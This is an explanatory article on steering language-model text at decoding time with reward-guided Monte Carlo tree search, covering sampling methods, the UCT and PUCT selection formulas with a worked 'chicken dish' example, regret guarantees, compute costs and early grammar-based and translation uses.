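# Steering language-model text at decoding time with reward-guided Monte Carlo tree search

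## Next-token choice, rewards and soft requirements

Reward-guided Monte Carlo tree search steers the text that a language model produces without retraining the model. A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Before choosing each token, the program tries out possible continuations, and a reward function scores each one on how well it meets some requirement, such as a cheerful tone or the absence of insults. The program then picks the token that led to better-scoring text. The search method comes from programs that play Go and chess, and researchers have since used it to control the sentiment of product reviews, toxic language and the consistency of recipes.

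### From probabilities to text

A language model takes the text so far and returns a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A neural network first gives each token a raw score, its logit. The softmax function then exponentiates the logits and divides each by the total, so that the results sum to one. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate this with the opening "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four words. Logits of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 become probabilities of 0.44 for "all", 0.33 for "the", 0.15 for "your" and 0.08 for "that". Once the program has picked a token it adds it to the text, and the model computes a fresh distribution. The probability of a whole text x is the product of the steps:

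p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁)

Training sets these probabilities. In pretraining, an optimiser adjusts the network's weights over an enormous body of text to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Fine-tuning continues the same procedure on a narrower collection, such as recipes. This changes the probabilities, but the model still produces one distribution per step. The obvious way to impose a requirement is to fine-tune the model on texts that meet it. In *PPL-MCTS*, a paper on tree search guided by a classifier, Chaffin, Claveau and Kijak (2022) object that this takes a separate model for every requirement, which is impractical when the model is large.

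Decoding turns next-token probabilities into text. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at each step. Beam search keeps k unfinished texts, extends each with likely next tokens, and retains the k extensions with the highest total probability. With k = 1, it is the same as greedy decoding.

Greedy decoding and beam search both aim for probable text, which is a poor goal for open-ended writing. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) had GPT-2 Large, a 2019 OpenAI model, continue the openings of web documents. Under greedy decoding, 73.66% of the outputs ended in a loop, with the same phrase appearing at least three times in a row. Beam search with 16 beams reduced this to 28.94%, compared with 0.28% in the human originals.

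Searching more thoroughly for the most probable text makes the output worse. In *Machine Translation Decoding beyond Beam Search*, Leblond, Alayrac and colleagues (2021) cite an experiment in which Felix Stahlberg and Bill Byrne computed the single most probable translation exactly. More than half the time, it was the empty sentence. Each added token multiplies the text's probability by a number below one, which favors short texts. In their survey *From Decoding to Meta-Generation*, Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues (2024) use the analogy of a coin that lands heads with probability 0.51. The most probable sequence of 100 flips is 100 heads, which is not a typical result.

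Sampling draws the next token at random, in proportion to its probability. Used on the full distribution it goes wrong in the opposite direction. Tens of thousands of unlikely tokens sit in the tail, each one rare, and together they turn up often enough to make the text incoherent. Common remedies reshape the distribution or cut the tail off:

- Temperature divides the logits by a constant before the softmax. At 0.5, "all" in the example above rises from 0.44 to 0.59.
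- Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens and rescales their probabilities to sum to one.
- Top-p sampling, also called nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. With p = 0.9 the example keeps "all", "the" and "your".

A fixed k is awkward because the number of plausible next tokens varies widely with context. When hundreds are plausible, a small k excludes most of them, and when only one or two make sense, a large k lets in nonsense. The top-p set grows when probability is spread over many tokens and shrinks when it is concentrated on a few.

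### A chicken dish without chicken

All of these methods rank a token by its probability given the text before it. A requirement on the whole text affects the choice only as far as the model's probabilities reflect it, and often they reflect it weakly. Taneja, Segal and Goodwin (2024), in *Monte Carlo Tree Search for Recipe Generation using GPT-2*, fine-tuned a model on recipes and found that it could produce an ingredient list for "Chicken Masala" with no chicken.

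After the list opens with onions and garlic, oil, salt, tomatoes and garam masala are all good candidates for the next line. Suppose, with invented numbers, that chicken has a probability of 0.15 at each of ten lines. Greedy decoding never picks it if something else is more probable each time. Sampling omits it with probability 0.85¹⁰, or about one list in five. No single line is a mistake, and the list is wrong only once it ends without chicken, when neither method can go back. Beam search keeps several lists at once, but it also ranks them by probability, so it may drop the one with chicken early.

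### Soft requirements and hard constraints

One response is to make chicken a hard constraint, a rule that every output must satisfy. The decoder enforces the rule by removing the tokens that would break it. Welleck and colleagues give the example of text that must follow a JSON schema, a fixed data format. At each step, a parser works out which tokens the schema allows next, and the decoder chooses among them. For the recipe, a program could block the end-of-list token until the word "chicken" has appeared. That guarantees the word, but "2 cups chicken stock" would also satisfy the rule. A template that is too tight can also exclude valid text.

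Many requirements have no such rule. For example, nobody can list the tokens that make a review ungrateful or a story incoherent. A soft requirement raises the score of a text that meets it but still allows texts that don't. Many papers call this a "soft constraint", but the terminology varies enough to mislead. Chaffin and colleagues call their task "constrained" generation although all its requirements are soft, while Welleck and colleagues use "constrained" only for strict rules and call the soft kind "controlled".

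The reward function computes the score. It can be a few lines of hand-written code that calculate, for instance, the share of ingredients in the dish's name that also appear in the list. It can also be a discriminator, a classifier trained to estimate the probability that a text has a given property. A weighted sum combines several requirements into one number, so success on one requirement can offset failure on another.

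### Writing as a sequence of decisions

Once a reward is defined, writing is much like a game. Leblond and colleagues treat translation as a Markov decision process, the standard formal model of step-by-step choice, and Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2023), in *Don't throw away your value model!*, use nearly the same terms for text in general. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, and an action is the next token. Each action has only one possible result, which is the old text with that token added. The language model is the policy, which gives a probability to every action in every state. The reward is zero until an end-of-text token closes the text, and the reward function then scores it.

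Steering is difficult because the reward can be measured only once the text is finished. Scoring every possible text is infeasible, since a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens allows about 6 × 10⁴⁴ different texts of just ten tokens. Any method that steers during writing therefore has to judge unfinished text by predicting the reward the finished text will receive.

Confusing the two causes problems. For example, after "2 onions; 3 cloves garlic" the ingredient rule above returns zero, even though nothing is wrong with the list so far. Trained classifiers have a similar problem. Chaffin and colleagues argue that their probabilities become more meaningful as the text grows and may be reliable only near the end, so a decoder that relies on them from the first token can make poor choices early and then drift further. The two main solutions are to sample a continuation (a rollout), which gives the reward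 function more text to score, or to use a value model, a network trained to predict the completed text's reward from an unfinished one.

### The target: likely text that meets the requirement

Write c for the requirement and x for a text. What the user wants is text that is probable given that the requirement holds, and Bayes' rule says how to get it from the pieces at hand:

p(x | c) ∝ p(c | x) · p(x)

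The sign ∝ means "proportional to". The omitted divisor, p(c), is the same for every text, so it does not affect how the texts rank. The language model supplies p(x), and a discriminator supplies p(c | x), the probability that text x meets requirement c.

For example, the model might give ingredient list A, which has no chicken, five times the probability of list B, which has some. If the discriminator scores A at 0.05 and B at 0.95, the products of probability and score are in the ratio 0.25 to 0.95, so B ranks higher. A jumble of poultry words might score 0.99 but have only a millionth of B's probability. It would rank first on the discriminator's score alone, but it ranks far below both lists when the score is multiplied by the probability.

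The two factors conflict because they are high for different kinds of text. The model assigns high probability to ordinary text like that in its training data, which may have nothing to do with c. The discriminator's score is highest for text that shows the property most blatantly, even if nobody would write it. The same conflict appears in methods that involve no search. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026) tested techniques that steer a model by altering its internal activations. When the techniques succeeded in introducing a topic, fluency dropped markedly, partly because the text became repetitive.

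The weight given to each factor is a choice. Chaffin and colleagues add an exponent α between 0 and 1 and score a text by p(c | x)^α · p(x)^(1−α). The score depends only on the discriminator at α = 1 and only on the language model at α = 0. For rewards that are not probabilities, the survey by Welleck and colleagues gives a more general target, p(x) · exp(r(x)/β), where r is the reward. A large β keeps the target close to the model's distribution, while a small β lets the reward dominate. Setting r to the logarithm of p(c | x) and β to 1 gives the product from Bayes' rule. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training chatbots on people's preferences, adjusts a model's weights towards the same target.

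A reward can also guide a model's text without changing its weights. Best-of-n, or re-ranking, samples n complete texts and keeps the one with the highest score. One-step guidance scores the text with each likely next token appended, and shifts probability towards the tokens that score well. Tree search explores several tokens ahead, concentrating on the branches that have scored well, before choosing the next token.

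For the chicken dish, best-of-n is probably enough. If one list in five lacks chicken, ten samples will include such a list about 89% of the time. If only one text in a thousand meets the requirement, 50 samples will include one about 5% of the time, and the case for steering the text as it is generated is much stronger.

### Perplexity and Self-BLEU

A reward says nothing about whether the text still reads well, so experiments report other measures beside it. The commonest is perplexity, which measures how surprising a text of n tokens is to a language model:

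perplexity(x) = p(x)^(−1/n)

If the model gives every token a probability of one quarter, the perplexity is 4. Researchers who steer text often compute perplexity with a second model, so that the steered model isn't used to evaluate its own text. Jurafsky and Martin warn that perplexities are hard to compare between models that split text into tokens differently.

Low perplexity indicates fluency only up to a point, although papers tend to equate the two. In the GPT-2 experiment by Holtzman and colleagues, human text had a perplexity of 12.38. Sampling from the full distribution produced incoherent text with a perplexity of 22.73. But greedy decoding scored 1.50 and beam search 1.48, far below human text, and their outputs were full of loops. A sensible goal is a perplexity near that of human text. Seven years later, Macocco and colleagues make the same criticism and add that well-formed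 but stylistically complex text can score badly. In their tests, a much cruder measure, the number of distinct words divided by the total number of words, tracked fluency more closely than perplexity did.

Perplexity can also miss plain errors. In *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) studied models that copy strings of bits. They proved, for a broad class of the Transformer networks behind current language models, that if a model copies some endless string with complete certainty, there are other long strings that it copies wrongly while its perplexity on them approaches the perfect score of 1. In their test case, a row of zeros ending in a single one, the model gets the last symbol wrong, but perplexity is averaged over the whole string, so one error in a long string barely changes it. A missing chicken may affect perplexity even less,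 because every ingredient on the list was a likely one.

Self-BLEU measures how alike a system's outputs are. BLEU, a score from machine translation, counts the short word sequences that a text shares with reference texts. Self-BLEU scores each output using the other outputs as references, then averages the results. A high value means low diversity.

Self-BLEU does not measure quality. In the GPT-2 experiment, full sampling scored 0.28 and human text 0.31, so the incoherent outputs rated as slightly more diverse than the human text. The score also reveals little about repetition within a text. Beam search and one low-temperature top-k setting both scored 0.44, although 28.94% of the beam search outputs ended in loops, compared with 8.86% of the top-k outputs. And because Self-BLEU matches words, it treats two outputs that make the same point in different words as different. Macocco and colleagues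 measure similarity of meaning separately, by comparing numerical representations of whole texts.

Both measures tend to get worse as texts get longer, so Chaffin and colleagues fixed the number of tokens for every method they compared. In their results on Amazon reviews, a method could do well on one measure and badly on another. When a discriminator picked the best of several reviews generated by top-p sampling, 99% had the intended sentiment according to a separate classifier, and Self-BLEU was only 0.17, but perplexity was 16.5. When it picked from beam search outputs, perplexity fell to 3.14, but accuracy dropped to 88% and Self-BLEU rose to 0.85.

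## How the tree search picks the next token

Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) chooses the next token by growing a tree of possible continuations. The root is the prompt plus the text written so far, and each child node extends its parent's text by one token. When the search budget runs out, the decoder emits one of the tokens directly below the root. The search then runs again for the following token.

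### From Go programs to language models

Monte Carlo tree search was developed for computer Go, where nobody could write a reliable formula for how good a position was in an unfinished game. Scoring unfinished text with a reward function is similarly hard. Monte Carlo evaluation instead plays the position out to the end many times with random moves and averages the final scores. Earlier programs had combined this with a tree, but they permanently cut off moves that looked bad, so they could lose a good move after a few unlucky games. Coulom (2006), in *Efficient Selectivity and Backup Operators in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, removed these permanent cuts. Coulom's program Crazy Stone searched promising moves more often but always left every move some chance of being searched. It won 61 of 100 games against Indigo, a strong program of the older kind.

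In the same year, *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning* (Kocsis and Szepesvári, 2006) gave a simpler rule for dividing the effort, along with a proof. It treats each node as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler faces a row of slot machines with unknown payouts and wants to play the best one, but has to try the others to find out which it is. Kocsis and Szepesvári applied an existing solution to this problem, UCB1, separately at every node of the tree. They named the result UCT, for "upper confidence bounds applied to trees".

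DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero replaced the random games with a neural network. The network, described in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017), takes a position and returns a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. The program's Elo rating was 3,055 when it simply played the network's most probable move, and 5,185 when it also used the search. A player rated 200 points higher than an opponent wins about three games in four.

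A language model already provides the first of the two outputs of AlphaGo Zero's network, a probability for every possible next step. Chaffin and colleagues, Taneja and colleagues, and Liu and colleagues adopted AlphaGo Zero's selection formula, with tokens in place of moves. In Go, a position that is good for one player is bad for the other, so Crazy Stone reverses the sign of a score at each level of the tree. A text has only one writer, so the search passes the score up the tree unchanged.

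### Select, expand, evaluate, back up

A simulation is one full pass of the search, and it has four steps:

1. Select. Start at the root and move down the tree, at each node taking the child with the highest value of a selection formula, until reaching a leaf, a node that the search has not yet expanded.
2. Expand. Run the language model on the leaf's text and create a child for each likely next token, storing that token's probability as its prior.
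3. Evaluate. Get a score for the leaf, either directly or by first sampling a continuation.
4. Back up. Return along the path to the root, adding one to the visit count of each node and updating its score.

The word "simulation" is easy to misread in this literature, because both Chaffin and colleagues and Taneja and colleagues use it for the evaluation step alone.

Text differs most from Go in the expansion step. A Go position allows at most 362 moves, while a language model's vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens. Both Taneja and colleagues and Liu and colleagues therefore create children only for the k most probable tokens. Taneja and colleagues also rescale the priors, as top-k sampling does. This top-k cut works like the pruning that Coulom wanted to avoid, because a token outside the list never gets a node, however long the search runs.

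The search can evaluate a leaf by rollout or by direct scoring. Chaffin and colleagues describe rollouts that run to the end of the text, while Taneja and colleagues stop after a fixed number of tokens. Each rollout is a single random sample, so another rollout from the same leaf could give a quite different score. Direct scoring applies a classifier or a value model to the unfinished text. It takes far less computation and has no sampling noise, but the search loses some of its ability to look ahead.

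The backup step usually gives each node the average of all the scores that have passed through it, but it can use the maximum instead. For text, the maximum seems more logical because the decoder can follow the best continuation and ignore the rest. For example, a token that leads to nine dull sentences and one excellent one has a low average score but a high maximum.

Coulom tested the average and the maximum on 1,500 positions from 9 × 9 Go, comparing each estimate with a later one based on twice as many simulations. With 128 simulations, the average was too low by 3.3 points of game score and the maximum was too high by 37. When many scores are noisy, the highest one probably belongs to the luckiest move. The average had the smaller typical error up to 32,768 simulations, and the maximum had the smaller one at 65,536. A text search with 50 simulations is far below the range where the maximum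 did better, although part of the noise in Coulom's test came from random play. Scoring fragments directly avoids that noise, but a maximum would still favor whichever fragment the classifier overrated most.

When selection reaches the end-of-text token, the text is complete and there is nothing to expand, so the reward function can score the text exactly. Liu and colleagues then go straight to the backup step. If the program abandoned the simulation instead, the visit counts along the path would be too low. If a later simulation returns to the same finished text, it adds the same reward and one more visit.

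### The selection formula

UCT scores each child a of a node as follows:

UCT(a) = Q(a) + C · √(ln N / n(a))

Q(a) is the average score of the simulations that went through a, n(a) is the number of those simulations, N is the number of visits to the parent node, and ln is the natural logarithm. The constant C, which is √2 in UCB1, sets how much the search explores. The first term favors children with high average scores. The second is an exploration bonus, which shrinks each time the search visits a and slowly grows while it visits other children.

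UCT in its usual form tries every child once before it tries any child twice, because the bonus is infinite when a child has no visits (n(a) = 0). This is reasonable with eight possible moves, but with 50 candidate tokens and 50 simulations, the search would use every simulation to try each token once.

AlphaGo Zero's formula, PUCT, uses the prior to avoid this:

PUCT(a) = Q(a) + c · P(a) · √N / (1 + n(a))

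P(a) is the prior, the probability that the language model gives to token a, and c is again a constant that sets the amount of exploration. The 1 in the denominator keeps the bonus finite when a token has no visits. Because probable tokens get a larger bonus, the search visits them early and may take a long time to reach improbable ones.

The formula needs starting values for Q and N. Silver and colleagues set Q to 0 for a child with no visits, as do Taneja and colleagues. If N counts only visits to the children, it is zero in the first simulation, so every bonus is zero and the prior has no influence on the first choice. Liu and colleagues instead count the evaluation of a node as its first visit, so N starts at 1.

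### Water, chicken or salt

Suppose the decoder is writing the next line of an ingredient list for a chicken dish and has three candidate tokens. "Water" has a prior of 0.6, "chicken" 0.3 and "salt" 0.1. To keep the arithmetic simple, let every visit to a token return the same reward: 0.4 for water, 0.8 for chicken and 0.4 for salt. Set c to 1, start unvisited scores at 0, and start the parent's count at 1. PUCT then gives these values:

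| Simulation | Water | Chicken | Salt | Visited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.100 | water |
| 2 | 0.824 | 0.424 | 0.141 | water |
| 3 | 0.746 | 0.520 | 0.173 | water |
| 4 | 0.700 | 0.600 | 0.200 | water |
| 5 | 0.668 | 0.671 | 0.224 | chicken |
| 6 | 0.694 | 1.167 | 0.245 | chicken |
| 10 | 0.779 | 0.958 | 0.316 | chicken |

In the second simulation, for example, N is 2 and water has one visit, so its value is 0.4 + 0.6 × √2 / 2 = 0.824. The search keeps choosing water at first because water's prior is high and chicken has not yet been evaluated. Each visit to water shrinks water's bonus and raises chicken's. In the fifth simulation, chicken has the higher value, so the search visits it and finds that it is worth 0.8. It then visits chicken every time up to the tenth simulation.

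After five simulations, "water" has 4 visits, "chicken" has 1 and the third token has 0. A decoder would emit "water" if it chose the most visited token, but "chicken" if it chose the token with the highest average score. After ten simulations, the counts are 4, 6 and 0, and both rules give "chicken".

The score rule reacts faster, but after five simulations it relies on a single visit. This is harmless here because the rewards are fixed, but with rollouts, one unusually high sample could decide the token. The visit rule uses more evidence, since a token has to keep scoring well to collect visits, but it is slower. Chicken does not take the lead in visits until the ninth simulation. Kocsis and Szepesvári use the score rule, as do Taneja and colleagues, while Chaffin and colleagues emit the most visited token.

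Both Silver and colleagues and Liu and colleagues turn the visit counts into probabilities proportional to n(a)^(1/τ), from which they can draw at random. The temperature τ works much as it does in ordinary sampling. If water has 4 visits and chicken has 6, τ = 1 gives water a 40% chance and chicken a 60% chance. As τ approaches zero, the most visited token's probability approaches 100%. AlphaGo Zero used τ = 1 for the first 30 moves of its training games to make the games differ. In text generation, drawing at random in this way gives some variety across repeated runs of the same prompt.

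After the decoder emits "chicken", the chicken node becomes the new root and the program discards the water and salt branches. The new root keeps its subtree, including all the counts and scores, so the next search can reuse them. The most visited token tends to have the largest subtree, so choosing it also tends to save the most work.

### Tokens the search never reaches

The search does not visit "salt" in the first ten simulations. If we continue the example by hand, it first visits "salt" at about the seventieth. The delay is harmless here because "salt" is no better than "water", but it is a problem when the reward function would give an improbable token a high score.

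Suppose chicken has a prior of 0.02 and the other two tokens share the rest. Until the search visits chicken, its score is 0.02 × √N. The other tokens score at least 0.4 even without their bonuses, so the search cannot select chicken until √N passes 20, which takes more than 400 simulations. The other tokens' bonuses delay the first visit to nearly 500. Chicken's reward of 0.8 makes no difference, because a token's reward affects its score only after a visit. With the same settings, a token needs a prior of roughly 0.07 to get even one visit in 50 simulations, and roughly 0.13 in 20 simulations. The search therefore never visits many of the k children that expansion creates.

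Grill, Altché and colleagues (2020) point out the same weakness in game programs in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*. Because selection is deterministic, the search needs a large simulation budget before it tries some actions even once. AlphaGo Zero addressed this during training by mixing random noise into the priors at the root, with a weight of 0.25, so that any move might be tried.

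Liu and colleagues use two gentler remedies for text. They flatten the priors by applying a temperature above 1. At a temperature of 2, chicken's prior rises from 0.02 to about 0.1, and the search first visits it after about 30 to 35 simulations. They also start each unvisited child at its parent's estimated value instead of 0. If that value is 0.4, chicken's score no longer puts it at a disadvantage to water before its first visit. Even with a prior of 0.02, it gets that visit after about 50 simulations, so the change has the same effect as running ten times as many simulations.

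The scale of the rewards matters for the same reason, so a value of c that works for one reward function may not work for another. If all three rewards in the original example are multiplied by ten and c stays at 1, the search takes about 180 simulations to try "chicken", which has a prior of 0.3, instead of five. The bonus is tiny compared with the scores, so the search settles on the first token it tries. Liu and colleagues had this problem with values in the tens, and their search degenerated into greedy decoding until they changed the starting scores.

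### What the regret guarantee assumes

Papers on text generation sometimes cite a theoretical guarantee for the method. Chaffin and colleagues, for example, note that the regret has an upper bound, and take this as assurance that the search does not waste computation. In bandit theory, regret is the total reward a gambler loses by not always playing the best machine. For a large class of payouts, regret grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of plays under any strategy, and UCB1 achieves that rate.

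Kocsis and Szepesvári extended the analysis to trees, which took extra work because a node's payout changes as the search below it improves. Their theorem covers a tree of fixed depth D, with K actions at every node, rewards between 0 and 1, and an exploration bonus multiplied by D. As the number of simulations n grows, the error in the root's expected value shrinks in proportion to log(n)/n, and the probability of choosing a wrong action at the root goes to zero.

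The theorem limits how fast visits to a worse token grow as simulations are added, but the limit can be too loose to be useful when there are few simulations. In the simplest case analyzed, a tree one level deep with two tokens whose rewards differ by 0.4, the bound on the expected number of visits to the worse token is about 200 · ln(n) + 5, where n is the number of simulations. For 50 simulations this is 788, which is more than the total number of visits, so the bound rules nothing out. It drops below the number of simulations only at nearly 1,500. Real searches do much better than the bound, so the bound doesn't explain why they work well.

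UCT can perform far worse in deeper trees. In *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search*, Coquelin and Munos (2007) construct a tree that misleads it. At each step, one action ends the search with a fixed reward and the other continues. In a tree of depth 20, leaving at the first step pays 0.95, leaving at the second pays 0.90, and so on down to 0. Only the path that continues all 20 times earns the full reward of 1. Because leaving earlier pays more than leaving later, the early rewards steer UCT away from the best path, and its regret becomes logarithmic only after an extremely long preliminary phase.

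*Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants* (Orseau and Munos, 2024) corrects an error in the 2007 proofs and extends the result to the AlphaGo family. With equal priors and an exploration constant of 4, PUCT needs more than 10²⁰⁰ simulations to find the best path at depth 20, even though the whole tree has only about a million end points and checking them all would be easy. The result depends on the search returning to finished paths it has already scored, so this particular bound would not apply to a program that skipped them. But text poses the same general kind of problem, because a story may need several unpromising sentences before a good ending, and a search guided by average scores is unlikely to continue that far.

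*Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods* (2012) argues that worst-case analyses do not explain why UCT succeeds in Go with the limited number of iterations available during play. When Kocsis and Szepesvári tested UCT on random game trees, the number of simulations it needed to find the right move grew roughly as the square root of the number of final positions. If that held for text, 50 simulations with 50 candidates per node would be enough to look two tokens ahead. The prior should allow the search to look further ahead by concentrating it on a few candidates.

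Two more of the theorem's assumptions fail in text generation, and a bigger search budget fixes neither. The theorem assumes that the search can try all K actions, but top-k expansion removes most of the vocabulary, so the search can at best find the best text among those that remain. The theorem also takes the reward as given, so an endless search would find whatever text the reward function scores highest, even if that score is a mistake.

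Low regret may not be the right goal. A gambler loses money by playing a bad machine, but a search that examines a bad token loses only some time. Before UCT was in general use, Coulom pointed out that exploring bad moves is harmless as long as the program finally selects a good one. Decoding uses search to choose one token at a time, and Domshlak and Feldman argue in *To UCT, or not to UCT?* that UCT is unlikely to be the best fit for problems of this form.

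### How the prior restrains the search

A more useful piece of theory concerns what PUCT does with a finite budget. Its designers put the formula together by hand, but Grill and colleagues showed that it approximately solves a well-defined problem. Write y(a) for the share of visits that token a receives. PUCT steers these shares towards the y that maximises

Σ q(a) · y(a) − λ · KL(P, y)

Here q(a) is the current average score of token a, so the first term is the expected score of a token drawn from y. KL(P, y) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum of P(a) · log(P(a)/y(a)) over all tokens. It is zero when y equals the prior and grows as they diverge. The objective therefore favours moving visits to high-scoring tokens but penalises moving away from the language model's own distribution. Optimisation with such a penalty is called regularised.

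The weight of the penalty depends on the budget:

λ = c · √N / (K + N)

In this formula N is the number of visits the children have received, and K is the number of children. For large N, λ is close to c/√N, so four times as many simulations halve the pull of the prior. The solution has a simple form:

y(a) = λ · P(a) / (α − q(a))

α is the number that makes the tokens' shares sum to one. A token's share is proportional to its prior and rises steeply as its score approaches α.

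With the rewards from the worked example, this solution gives "chicken" an ideal share of visits of 0.67 for 10 simulations, 0.79 for 50 and 0.96 for 1,600, the number AlphaGo Zero used for each move in training. Its prior is 0.3. "Water" has a prior of 0.6, and its share falls to 0.29, 0.18 and 0.04. The language model still influences the outcome considerably when the budget is small, but the reward function determines it almost entirely when the budget is large.

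The formula closely resembles the target p(x) · exp(r(x)/β), which balances a text's probability against its reward, with λ corresponding to β. The difference in form comes from the direction of the divergence. If KL(y, P) replaced KL(P, y), the solution would be exactly P(a) · exp(q(a)/λ). Also, the user sets β, whereas λ decreases automatically during the search.

This gives some support to Chaffin and colleagues' remark that their texts remain well written even when the score comes from the discriminator alone, because PUCT already takes the language model's probabilities into account. It also means that raising the number of simulations to get a higher reward weakens this protection of fluency, unless c rises in proportion to √N. Liu and colleagues did find that more simulations generally hurt fluency, but they raised k along with the budget, so the two effects are hard to separate.

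The result warrants some caution because the visit shares only approximate the ideal solution. Grill and colleagues prove that no share is off by more than (K − 1)/(K + N) if the scores stay constant. With 50 children (K) and 50 simulations (N), that bound is 0.49, which is too loose to guarantee much. In practice the scores also change during the search, so the bound may not hold.

The result also concerns the distribution of visits, and a decoder that always emits the most visited token discards the rest of that distribution. The score rule goes further by ignoring the prior in the final choice, so the prior affects only which tokens get visited. After five simulations, this rule emitted "chicken" on one visit, although "water" had four.

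Staying close to the language model preserves its faults as well as its fluency. Chaffin and colleagues found that their search produced repetitive patterns similar to those of greedy decoding, and they had to add a penalty on tokens already in the text.

Grill and colleagues also tried using the exact solution in place of visit counts, so that a good score counts as soon as the search finds it. They tested this on the game Ms. Pac-Man, which has at most 18 actions. With 5 simulations per step, the exact solution did clearly better than a standard search, and from about 24 simulations the two performed similarly. The advantage seems to depend on the number of simulations per action. Fifty simulations give nearly three per action in Ms. Pac-Man but one per candidate in a text search with 50 candidates, so the exact solution might well help with text.

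### The cost of each token

Let S be the number of simulations per emitted token and L the length of a rollout in tokens. Each simulation runs the language model once to expand the leaf, L more times for the rollout, and the reward function once:

cost per token ≈ S · [(1 + L) · M + R]

M is the cost of one step of the language model, and R the cost of one reward evaluation. Ordinary decoding costs M.

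With direct scoring, L is zero. If the scorer is a network as large as the language model, R equals M and each token takes 2S · M of compute, the estimate that Liu and colleagues give for their own method. At 50 simulations, that is 100 times the compute of ordinary decoding. Rollouts take much more. Taneja and colleagues use 20 simulations with 30-token rollouts, which require 620 language-model steps per emitted token, although their hand-written reward takes almost no compute. If each rollout runs to the end of the text, L averages half the text's length, so the total compute grows with the square of that length. A 100-token text with 50 simulations per token would take about 250,000 steps, compared with 100 for ordinary decoding.

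Reusing the subtree lowers these figures somewhat. Liu and colleagues calculate that at least S/k nodes carry over from one token to the next, and usually many more. Caching the model's intermediate results speeds up both ordinary decoding and tree search, so the ratio between them stays the same.

Simulations are hard to run in parallel because each one uses the counts and scores from previous ones. AlphaGo Zero evaluated positions in batches of eight, and temporarily marked down the paths already in progress so that its parallel threads would spread out. Text systems can also search for several texts at once, as the code released by Chaffin and colleagues does. Best-of-n avoids this difficulty because its samples are independent, and 620 steps per token would be enough to generate 620 complete texts.

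## First uses of the search for text, 2014 to 2021

The first programs to write sentences with Monte Carlo tree search assembled them from grammar rules and scored the results with fairly simple formulas, without a neural language model to guide them. Researchers began combining the search with neural translation and summarisation models only around 2020.

### Grammar rules as moves

McKinley and Ray (2014), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach to Natural Language Generation*, built a program called STRUCT, which takes a grammar, a list of facts about a small world, and a list of logical statements to express. For example, any sentence about a red dog expresses "red(d), dog(d)". A state is a partial sentence, stored as a grammar tree. An action attaches another piece of grammar, which adds a word. The reward counts how many of the requested statements the partial sentence already expresses.

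STRUCT searches with a modified UCT. It tries many actions instead of exploring a few deeply, because almost every word affects the reward. It also picks the action that led to the best single result, whereas ordinary UCT picks the one with the best average result. McKinley and Ray reason that averages suit games against an opponent, and generating a sentence involves no opponent.

McKinley and Ray compared STRUCT with CRISP, an older generator that treats writing as a logical planning problem. The task was to distinguish one dog from all the others by adding adjectives. CRISP needed about a second or less for fewer than five adjectives and more than 100 seconds for some sentences with ten. With fifteen, it crashed after 90 minutes. STRUCT handled as many as 25. The comparison is only limited evidence for tree search, because STRUCT searched just one step ahead. McKinley and Ray chose that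 depth because every useful adjective raises the reward immediately.

"The dog which ate the treat chased the cat" is a better test because the search has to look three steps ahead to produce it. Adding "which" to a finished sentence about a dog and a cat brings no reward until "ate" and "treat" have been added too. STRUCT produced such sentences, which CRISP apparently could not. STRUCT also handled negative requests, such as identifying a black cat without using the word "black".

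In *Human-like Natural Language Generation Using Monte Carlo Tree Search*, Kumagai, Kobayashi and colleagues (2016) had a harder scoring problem because they wanted sentences that sound natural. The search states are partial syntax trees, and the actions are 7,220 grammar rules taken from short sentences in the Brown corpus, a collection of American English. From each new node, a rollout applies rules at random until the sentence is complete. A classifier then checks whether the syntax resembles that of real sentences, and a trigram model, which estimates how likely each word is after the two before it, checks the word sequence. A sentence that passes both checks earns a reward of 1, one that passes only the syntax check earns 0.5, and all others earn 0.

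The classifier distinguished real syntax from random syntax with 98% accuracy, but when the search used only that check, it produced "all mass nudged no teacher", which the classifier scored at 0.999. Adding the trigram check and a list of words to write about improved the output somewhat. Given "dog", "eat" and "bread", the program produced "every dog eats his bread". Given "boy", "play" and "basketball", it produced "girls tennis played the rugby", because it also accepted words that occur in similar contexts to the given ones. Kumagai and colleagues did not compare the program with any other generator, so these samples are most of the evidence.

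Much of the computation in random rollouts goes to producing nonsense. In a follow-up paper, *Natural Language Generation Using Monte Carlo Tree Search*, Kumagai, Kobayashi and colleagues (2018) started the syntax trees from words strongly related to the given situation and made the search more likely to choose such words. A neural language model guides the search far better, and PUCT uses the model's probabilities as its prior.

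### What beam search gets wrong

Machine translation already had such models, and beam search worked well for it. Leblond and colleagues object that beam search looks for probable translations, while its users care about some other score. The empty translations mentioned earlier show that a probable translation can score very badly.

Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, translated 2,169 English sentences into German by exact search. Their program can abandon any unfinished translation that is already less probable than the best complete one found so far, because adding tokens only lowers the probability. The most probable translation was empty for 51.8% of the sentences, and exact search scored 2.1 BLEU, compared with 30.3 for beam search with ten beams. Beam search missed the most probable translation for 57.7% of the sentences, and its quality depended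 on those misses.

The problem with exact search is mostly length. Stahlberg and Byrne forced it to produce translations as long as the human ones, on the roughly half of the test set where they could run the comparison, and it scored 37.9, slightly better than beam search at 37.0. Probability is therefore a decent guide among translations of the right length. The usual fix, dividing the log-probability by the length, corrected the length but brought exact search only to 36.4, still below ordinary beam search.

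*High Quality Rather than High Model Probability* (Freitag, Grangier and colleagues, 2021) reached a similar view, finding that a model's probabilities correlate only weakly with translation quality. If that is right, searching harder for probable text is wasted effort, and the decoder should search directly for text that scores well on quality.

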